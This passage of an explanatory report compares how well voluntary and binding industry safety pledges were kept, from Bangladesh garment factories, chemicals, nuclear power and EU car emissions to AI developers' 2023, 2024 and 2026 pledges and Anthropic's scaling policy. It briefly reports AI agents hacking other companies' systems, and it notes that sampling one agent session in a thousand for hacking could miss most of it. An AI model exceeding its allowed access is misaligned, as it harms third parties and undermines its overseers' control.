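The Accord had gaps too. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) noted that the arbitration clause covered breaches of the contract but apparently not claims over workers' injuries. It also questioned whether a committee decision could be enforced abroad unless someone had first appealed it. Some duties were vague, such as the requirement that brands keep up their orders from the main factories for two years, which applied only if the business was "commercially viable". Neither scheme firmly obliged brands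 to fund repairs that a factory could not afford, according to NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017).

### Two cases in The Hague

Unions used the arbitration clause twice in the first five years. IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the Accord, brought a case against one brand in July 2016 and against another that October. They claimed the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards on time and had not ensured that the suppliers could pay for the work.

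In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear both cases, and they scheduled a hearing for the following March. Both brands settled before the hearing, one after 17 months of arbitration and the other after 15 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018), so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a union fund, according to IndustriALL. The repair money was at most about $13,000 per factory, or around 5% of the $250,000 to $350,000 that NYU Stern reports a typical factory needed. The brand still paid much more than it would have owed for the same conduct under the Alliance's agreement. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the unions' lawyers worked for free. Two cases of this length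 might otherwise have been hard to afford.

The arbitrators also kept the two brands' names secret, to balance public and private interests. Customers and investors therefore couldn't punish the brands, though many non-binding pledges depend on firms fearing that punishment. A legal penalty may partly replace the reputational one instead of adding to it.

It is hard to say whether two cases and a few million dollars were enough to deter other brands. To deter carelessness, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from it, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment, and nobody knows how many breaches went unchallenged. Late repairs were very common, but a factory could be late without the brands it supplied having broken the Accord.

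### Which scheme repaired more?

NYU Stern compiled figures that the two schemes published in early 2017. The 2018 figures in the last row come from the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* and Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Factories under repair or repaired, March 2017** | 1,580 | 676 |
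| **Faults fixed, early 2017** | 75% | 75.2% |
| **Factories behind schedule** | 94% | 35% |
| **Factories suspended or dropped** | 60 | 145 |
| **Faults fixed, 2018** | 84% in April | 93% in the final report |

These figures are no evidence that the binding scheme repaired a larger share of faults. The Alliance also accounted for 72 of the 79 factories that NYU Stern counted as fully repaired in 2017. By its final report, 428 Alliance factories had completed the main items in their first repair plans.

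One reason may be that the two schemes put similar pressure on the factories, which had to do the repairs. A factory in either scheme could lose its foreign customers if it refused. The Alliance seems to have carried out this threat more often. It suspended 145 factories, about a sixth of those it had dealt with, compared with about 4% for the Accord. The schemes differed mainly in what happened to a careless brand, which repair rates measure only indirectly.

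Suspensions can also improve the figures without making any building safer. Suppose a scheme has 100 factories, of which 82 have fixed 80% of their faults and 18 have fixed 40%. The average is about 73%. If the scheme suspends the 18 and stops counting them, the average rises to 80%, but the workers in those factories have less protection than before. NYU Stern warns that a brand that leaves a factory loses its means of improving conditions there.

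The schemes also counted repairs differently. The Accord's 75% included faults reported as fixed but not yet verified. The share of late factories depends on how demanding the deadlines were. If two schemes have fixed the same share of faults, the one with nearly three times the share of late factories probably had tighter deadlines.

Even perfect data would not isolate the effect of making commitments legally binding, because brands chose which scheme to join. Ahlquist and Mosley used US customs records to find companies that imported clothes from Bangladesh and could have joined either the Accord or the Alliance. Companies that sold under well-known brands, had publicly traded shares or imported a lot from Bangladesh were more likely to join. American companies were less likely to join, especially the Accord. A brand that feared lawsuits but cared about its reputation might have joined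 the Alliance and still been careful about safety.

The two schemes also overlapped because garment factories often sew for several brands at once. The Alliance's agreement provided for sharing inspection results with Accord members. When the Accord forced a repair at a shared factory, the Alliance could count it too. Alliance brands benefited from their rivals' enforcement in these cases, and nobody can observe how the Alliance would have done without the Accord.

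However, Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020) interviewed people across the industry for *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* and concluded that the Accord had substantially improved safety, particularly compared with the Sustainability Compact, the main public reform of those years. This suggests that organised pressure from buyers worked better than the public reform, but it doesn't show whether that pressure had to be legally binding.

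Neither scheme solved the problem of low participation. NYU Stern put the number of exporting factories at more than 7,100, and the two schemes together covered less than a third of them. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to members of either scheme. IndustriALL complained in 2018 that brands outside the Accord were getting a free ride. The treaty models predict this free-riding when outsiders share the benefits.

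### What followed

The Alliance closed at the end of its five years. Most of its members planned to continue through a local organisation, later named Nirapon. The Accord has lasted much longer, although a Bangladeshi court nearly stopped it. In 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord's successor to stop work in the country by 30 November. The contract was binding on brands and unions but not on the Bangladeshi state.

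The signatories eventually agreed to hand the inspections to a national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which began in June 2020. The brands' legal duties to the unions continued under new agreements in 2021 and 2023, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The 2023 agreement runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three. A version for Pakistan took effect again in January 2026, and more than 100 brands had re-signed it by February, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). The International Accord reported that by September 2026 the main agreement had a record 300 brands, which bought from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

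Legal force can't fully explain this record, because each agreement was binding only until it expired. Any brand could then leave without breaking a promise, and some did. Membership fell from 220 in 2015 to a little over 190 in 2018 before it recovered. Renewal had to be self-enforcing, even though the duties within each agreement were legally enforceable. Unions had a strong reason to ask for each renewal, and a brand that refused would have had to explain itself in public. The Alliance had no outside party with a similar reason to ask its members to renew.

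### Chemicals: a promise without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and in 1988 the American trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, process safety and other matters. They assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade the programme did not require independent certification.

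King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using a public register in which plants report their toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

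Members tended to be larger and dirtier companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up their improvement. The whole industry was becoming cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

That could simply mean slow improvers were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. If these factors are well chosen, the remaining difference between members and non-members is due to the programme.

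Membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% on average, perhaps because the programme's good reputation protected members from pressure they would otherwise have faced. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back three to four years. The estimate depends on instrumental variables whose validity nobody can fully test, and on companies' own emissions reports.

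The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

Both results make sense if companies keep the promises that they would be hurt by breaking. An explosion makes the news, damages the plant and reminds the public of Bhopal, so a careless firm suffers much of the harm itself. Slightly more pollution from a chimney attracts little attention. In the earlier breakdown of the payoffs, the accident cost *h* is large for the explosion and small for the pollution. Responsible Care therefore bears on both whether others can see a breach and how much of the harm falls on the firm that caused it.

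### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

American nuclear operators were also responding to a disaster when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO sent teams of engineers to inspect every plant, usually about every two years, and graded each one.

The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), so titled because another serious accident at any nuclear plant could have closed every operator's reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its grades from the public but announced them to a room of chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face the people whose business he was endangering.

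Embarrassment did not always lead a plant's owner to act. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. The regulator's power to close a plant gave the owner a reason to take advice it had been able to ignore, while INPO could examine management more closely than a regulator usually does.

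Insurance added a financial penalty. The operators' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The Price-Anderson Act also makes operators share the cost of a disaster. If an accident causes more harm than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit that is currently more than $150 million per reactor. One operator's carelessness is therefore a direct financial risk to all the others, an example of what Askell and colleagues call shared downside.

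Safety did improve. By the industry's figures, annual unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. There was also no group of American reactors outside INPO to compare with.

The nuclear industry also had the advantage that in the 1980s most reactors belonged to utilities with local monopolies, so a careless operator could not take customers from a careful one. In the earlier breakdown of the payoffs, a careless firm gains 3 only because it wins 4 from its rival, and without that 4 it loses 1. Many nuclear operators may have been close to this second case, where being careful is in a firm's own interest and an institute mainly has to help firms do it well.

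Electricity markets later became more competitive, which provides a partial check. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied reactors that utilities had sold to companies operating in competitive markets, and found no evidence that safety got worse. But these companies could not win a rival's customers by skipping maintenance, as a software company might by releasing early. They also earned more when a reactor ran without interruption, so safer operation was often more profitable.

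Comparing Responsible Care with INPO doesn't isolate the effect of the regulator, because the nuclear operators also had inspections, insurers, shared liability and little competition for customers. Peach Bottom is better evidence of the regulator's effect, because INPO criticised the same plant before and after the regulator stepped in.

### Cars: from a promise to a fine

The European car industry first made a non-binding commitment to cut carbon dioxide emissions and later came under a binding rule on them. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

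The public commitment set a target for the industry as a whole without dividing it among the companies. A carmaker that did nothing bore only a small part of the blame if the industry average missed the target, and one that spent heavily to meet it shared the credit with its rivals. The only sanction was the Commission's warning that it would consider legislation, which would apply to every firm regardless of its effort. Meeting the target was therefore a public good that each company could leave the others to provide.

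By 2008 the average for new cars in the EU was about 154 grams. The industry had made roughly 70% of the cut it had promised, and the Commission had already proposed a law. The 2009 regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so that the average would be 130 grams by 2015. A company that missed its target owed a fine for every car it sold. At first the fine was €5 for the first gram over the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would have owed €235 million.

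| | 1998 commitment | 2009 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Target (grams per km)** | 140 by 2008 | 130 by 2015 |
| **Result in the official test** | About 154 in 2008 | About 120 in 2015 |
| **Average yearly improvement** | 1.4% (1995–2008) | 3.5% (2008–2015) |

On paper, the yearly improvement more than doubled, and the industry met the new target two years early. The obvious explanation is the fines, which grew with the size of the breach and fell on the company responsible, but fuel prices also rose sharply in 2008, a recession pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several governments began to tax cars by their emissions. Some of the improvement probably also came from carmakers preparing for the law before it passed.

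A larger problem is that the official test took place in a laboratory. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), by the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the test results with fuel consumption on the road. In 2001, cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test, and in 2015 they used 42% more. The gap widened mostly after the regulation.

Applying those gaps to the official averages gives a rough estimate of emissions on the road. From 2001 to 2015, the official figure fell 29%, from about 170 grams to 120, while the on-road figure fell 8%, from about 185 to 170. Carmakers had learned to exploit the test's tolerances, for example by preparing cars specially for it, and had added technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic.

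Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described this problem in pay schemes, where a strong incentive tied to a poor measure mostly improves the score on that measure. The non-binding promise had used the same test, but companies had less reason to game it because they faced no fine. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017, eight years after adopting the fines.

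## Have AI developers kept the pledges they made together?

Like the European carmakers in 1998, AI developers have made joint pledges. They signed them at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. All three are non-binding, so no outside body can penalise a company for breaking the pledge itself, though a company that misleads the public might face a consumer-protection case.

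The companies signed the same text for each pledge, but no company's duties depend on what the others do, and none of the texts sets out how signatories may respond to a breach. Each pledge is therefore closer to a set of unilateral promises made together than to a reciprocal commitment.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
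| **Main promise** | Eight commitments, from testing models to labelling their output | Publish a safety framework for severe risks, and follow it | Four layers of controls and audits |
| **Deadline** | None | The next summit, in February 2025 | None in the text |
| **Who checks** | Nobody | Nobody in particular | An auditor that each company hires |
| **Penalty for a breach** | None | None | None |

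### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

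The commitments were loosely worded. For example, companies committed "generally" to protecting children and empowering their safety teams, with no standard for how much was enough. The original scope was also narrow. In the text given in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. Those commitments therefore required nothing of a company whose later models only equalled GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

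Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

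The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

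The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But all six had signed in July 2023, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. Inflection, the only other company in the July group, scored 37%, but it was an unusual case because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

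| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, which gives an average of 17%, while its tables give Palantir full marks, which gives 23%. Weight security was the weakest area either way. The 92% in the top row is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got full marks anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

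### Disclosure is not conduct

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company got the point for describing a safeguard in a public document, whether or not the safeguard worked, but scored zero if it guarded its weights well and published nothing about it. The difference between disclosure and practice is probably largest for security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief.

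Failing to disclose information was usually not a breach either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, but they thought it fair to judge the companies on disclosure because the companies had made their promises so publicly.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies got credit for a step in the right direction even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about claims that did not address what an indicator measured. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems, so it scored zero on that indicator.

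The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at one point in time. A company that would have tested its models anyway looks the same as one that started because it had promised to. Researchers who studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could compare members' pollution with that of non-members, before and after the members joined.

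### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul pledge included a promise that is much easier to check. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

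Each company set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", which made the promise less demanding than if somebody else had chosen them. A company could also revise its approach later if it explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm.

The signatories came from several countries, including China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. There were 16 at first and 20 by the time of the Paris summit, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The original 16 had done as follows:

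| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Before the Seoul summit** | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| **After Seoul, and on METR's list by March 2025** | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
| **Not on METR's list in March 2025** | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. The deadline seems to have influenced Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. It is hard to think of another reason for four rivals to publish so close together.

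xAI met the deadline only in form. Its document was a draft for unspecified future models, and the company said that it would publish a revised version within three months. It took about six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified a level of capability at which the company would pause development. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge, but a framework without a threshold for pausing omits much of what made the pledge demanding.

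The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, assessed the practices of seven developers in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Three of the other four, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, had signed the Seoul pledge.

A dispute about Google shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company that August of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google had described the March release as experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The pledge requires companies to be transparent about how they assess their models, but it doesn't specify when a report is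 due or who decides whether a company has complied. Under the Bangladesh Accord, a committee had 21 days to rule on a dispute.

### Four layers of control

The third pledge, a one-page White House accord, followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. Six executives signed it alongside President Trump on 29 September 2026. They were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Amodei and Jensen Huang), Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

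Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company is to have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
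- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

Several signatories had asked for more that month. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and cooperating globally. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

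| What signatories had asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in each company | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Coordination on the pace of progress | Meetings about safety standards, and no limit on pace |
| Global cooperation | Commitments by six American companies |
| Mandatory national rules | A statement that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

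The accord is therefore not a pacing agreement. It does not address the problem Anthropic and OpenAI described in June, when both argued that one company could not sensibly decide the pace alone.

Its supporters present it as a first step. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it a start that "the whole industry could come to". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended the general approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

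The best argument for the accord is its use of auditors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, points out that banks and public companies already rely on independent audits because management should not be the only judge of its own controls. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date.

Critics object that the accord mostly leaves the companies to supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, noted doubts about how strict and clear the controls are, and noted that they do not appear to cover the wider industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6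 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges.

The audits also have weaknesses that their defenders don't mention. The accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and each company chooses its own auditor. Even the Alliance in Bangladesh, the weaker of the two garment schemes, required its brands to choose inspectors from an approved list. The AI auditors also assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company plans to check one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, and does so, the control is operating as intended, even though it may miss nearly all the hacking.

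The reports go to each company's own board, so they do little to reassure rivals. In the stag hunt, B will be careful only if it is confident that A is being careful too, and it cannot get that confidence from an auditor's report that only A's directors read. It could get it if the six companies published their reports or exchanged them with each other.

### What happened after the signing

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that coordinates federal policy on AI. Its tasks include reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). When the group started work later that month, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force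 starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six signatories (with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, in xAI's place). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the milestones from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
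| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies are to draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It describes all of these as firm deadlines, but "aim to" is a weaker promise than the others, and it applies to the only step that involves reviewing companies' compliance. The accord's main progress in its first two months was setting these deadlines, none of which had arrived by early December.

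The dates still matter because nobody could have shown that a company was late under the original text. After 31 December, anyone can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and who the auditor is. But as with unenforced treaties, a good record in January might mean little, because several signatories already had safety teams and used outside evaluators.

### Private benefit or visibility?

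A company might keep a promise because it benefits directly from the promised behaviour, or because others would notice if it stopped. The two reasons could not be told apart under Responsible Care, because a chemical explosion is both expensive for the company and impossible to hide.

Private benefit seems to affect which commitments companies keep, even when failures are about equally visible. The scores for the 2023 pledge allow a partial test, because every indicator under public reporting concerns something that a company either published or didn't. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and 15 reported uses for which their models were unsuitable, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Buyers want to know what a model can do, and Wang and colleagues think market forces clearly encourage companies to tell them. Listing unsuitable uses may help a company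 disclaim responsibility for misuse, while safety results can put buyers off.

Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum reported safety evaluations, and none of the ten companies outside it did. Many of those ten made less capable models or mainly built products on other companies' models, so they may have had less to evaluate, which could explain the difference. Nearly all the companies at the frontier published results that could have embarrassed them.

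Model security would be a better test if outsiders could observe it. Stolen weights would hurt the company that owns them, so it has good reason to protect them even if outsiders never find out how well it does so. Security should therefore be strong if private benefit drives compliance, and weak if companies act only when others are watching. The low score for security shows only that companies published little about it, so it cannot settle the question.

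Most of the largest developers kept their Seoul promise to have a framework by the deadline, which was easy for outsiders to check, but few frameworks committed their owners to stop at a particular point. Visibility could explain this difference, since it takes an expert to see what a framework lacks. Private benefit could also explain it, because a document costs little to write and a commitment to stop could make a company lose its lead.

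The 2026 accord may produce the same pattern. A company can announce on 31 December that it has hired an auditor and get credit immediately. The accord does not require the company to tell the public or the other five signatories what the auditor finds.

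## What became of the pledges AI developers made alone?

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised on its own to stop work if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later that year, although no rival had promised to do the same.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also committed to test for dangerous capabilities at least every three months, using tests designed to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and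 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk, citing the danger of a race to the bottom. The policy made an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

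Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. No outside body could penalise a breach, and Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to provide some outside oversight.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put these filters into use in May 2025, along with the rest of its level 3 safeguards. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders, saying that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks in question. That may be right, but a company that sets its own standard can always adjust it just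 before having to meet it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and said it had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

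Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic therefore had weak evidence for persuading governments and rivals to act. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

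According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company had moved away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Critics replied that the promise was meant to bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on rivals' promises, it could have written that in the policy. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

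The 2023 text supports the critics, because its footnote ruled out using rivals' behaviour as a justification, as Anthropic did in 2026. But the promise had become conditional before 2026. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". In that case, it said, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

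Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went further by reversing the burden of proof. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival was dangerously careless. Since February 2026, it has had to delay only if it finds that its rivals are careful or far behind. As a result, the policy no longer requires care when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time.

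Wildeford had warned a year earlier, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that companies can leave such commitments at any time with few immediate repercussions. Anthropic's policy doesn't require advance notice of changes, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because it trusted the promise to pause would have had no time to adjust.

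### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

| What Anthropic finds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
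| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with one careless rival. The first is unlikely to apply soon if, as Amodei says, the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor at that level. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has a 70% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 24%.

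The second commitment gives rivals a reason to make their safety visible. In the stag hunt, where firm B wants to be careful only if firm A is too, B no longer risks being careful alone if it can prove its care and so oblige A to match it. But with more than two firms, B's proof achieves nothing if a third firm stays secretive or careless.

The third is close to a promise to match rivals' increases in care but not their reductions. But it covers only safeguards that are cheap for Anthropic to copy, which a rival could adopt with little fear of being undercut.

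Anthropic itself judges all three cases. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve, and the company must publish an assessment comparing its safeguards with its competitors', though rivals have no right to dispute it.

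Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Another change let the company share unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees instead of all regularly cleared staff. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table. According to Anthropic (2026), it had always been free to do so. Any company is free to pause, so rivals can learn Anthropic's attitude from the statement, but it gives them no commitment to rely on.

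### OpenAI's permission to relax

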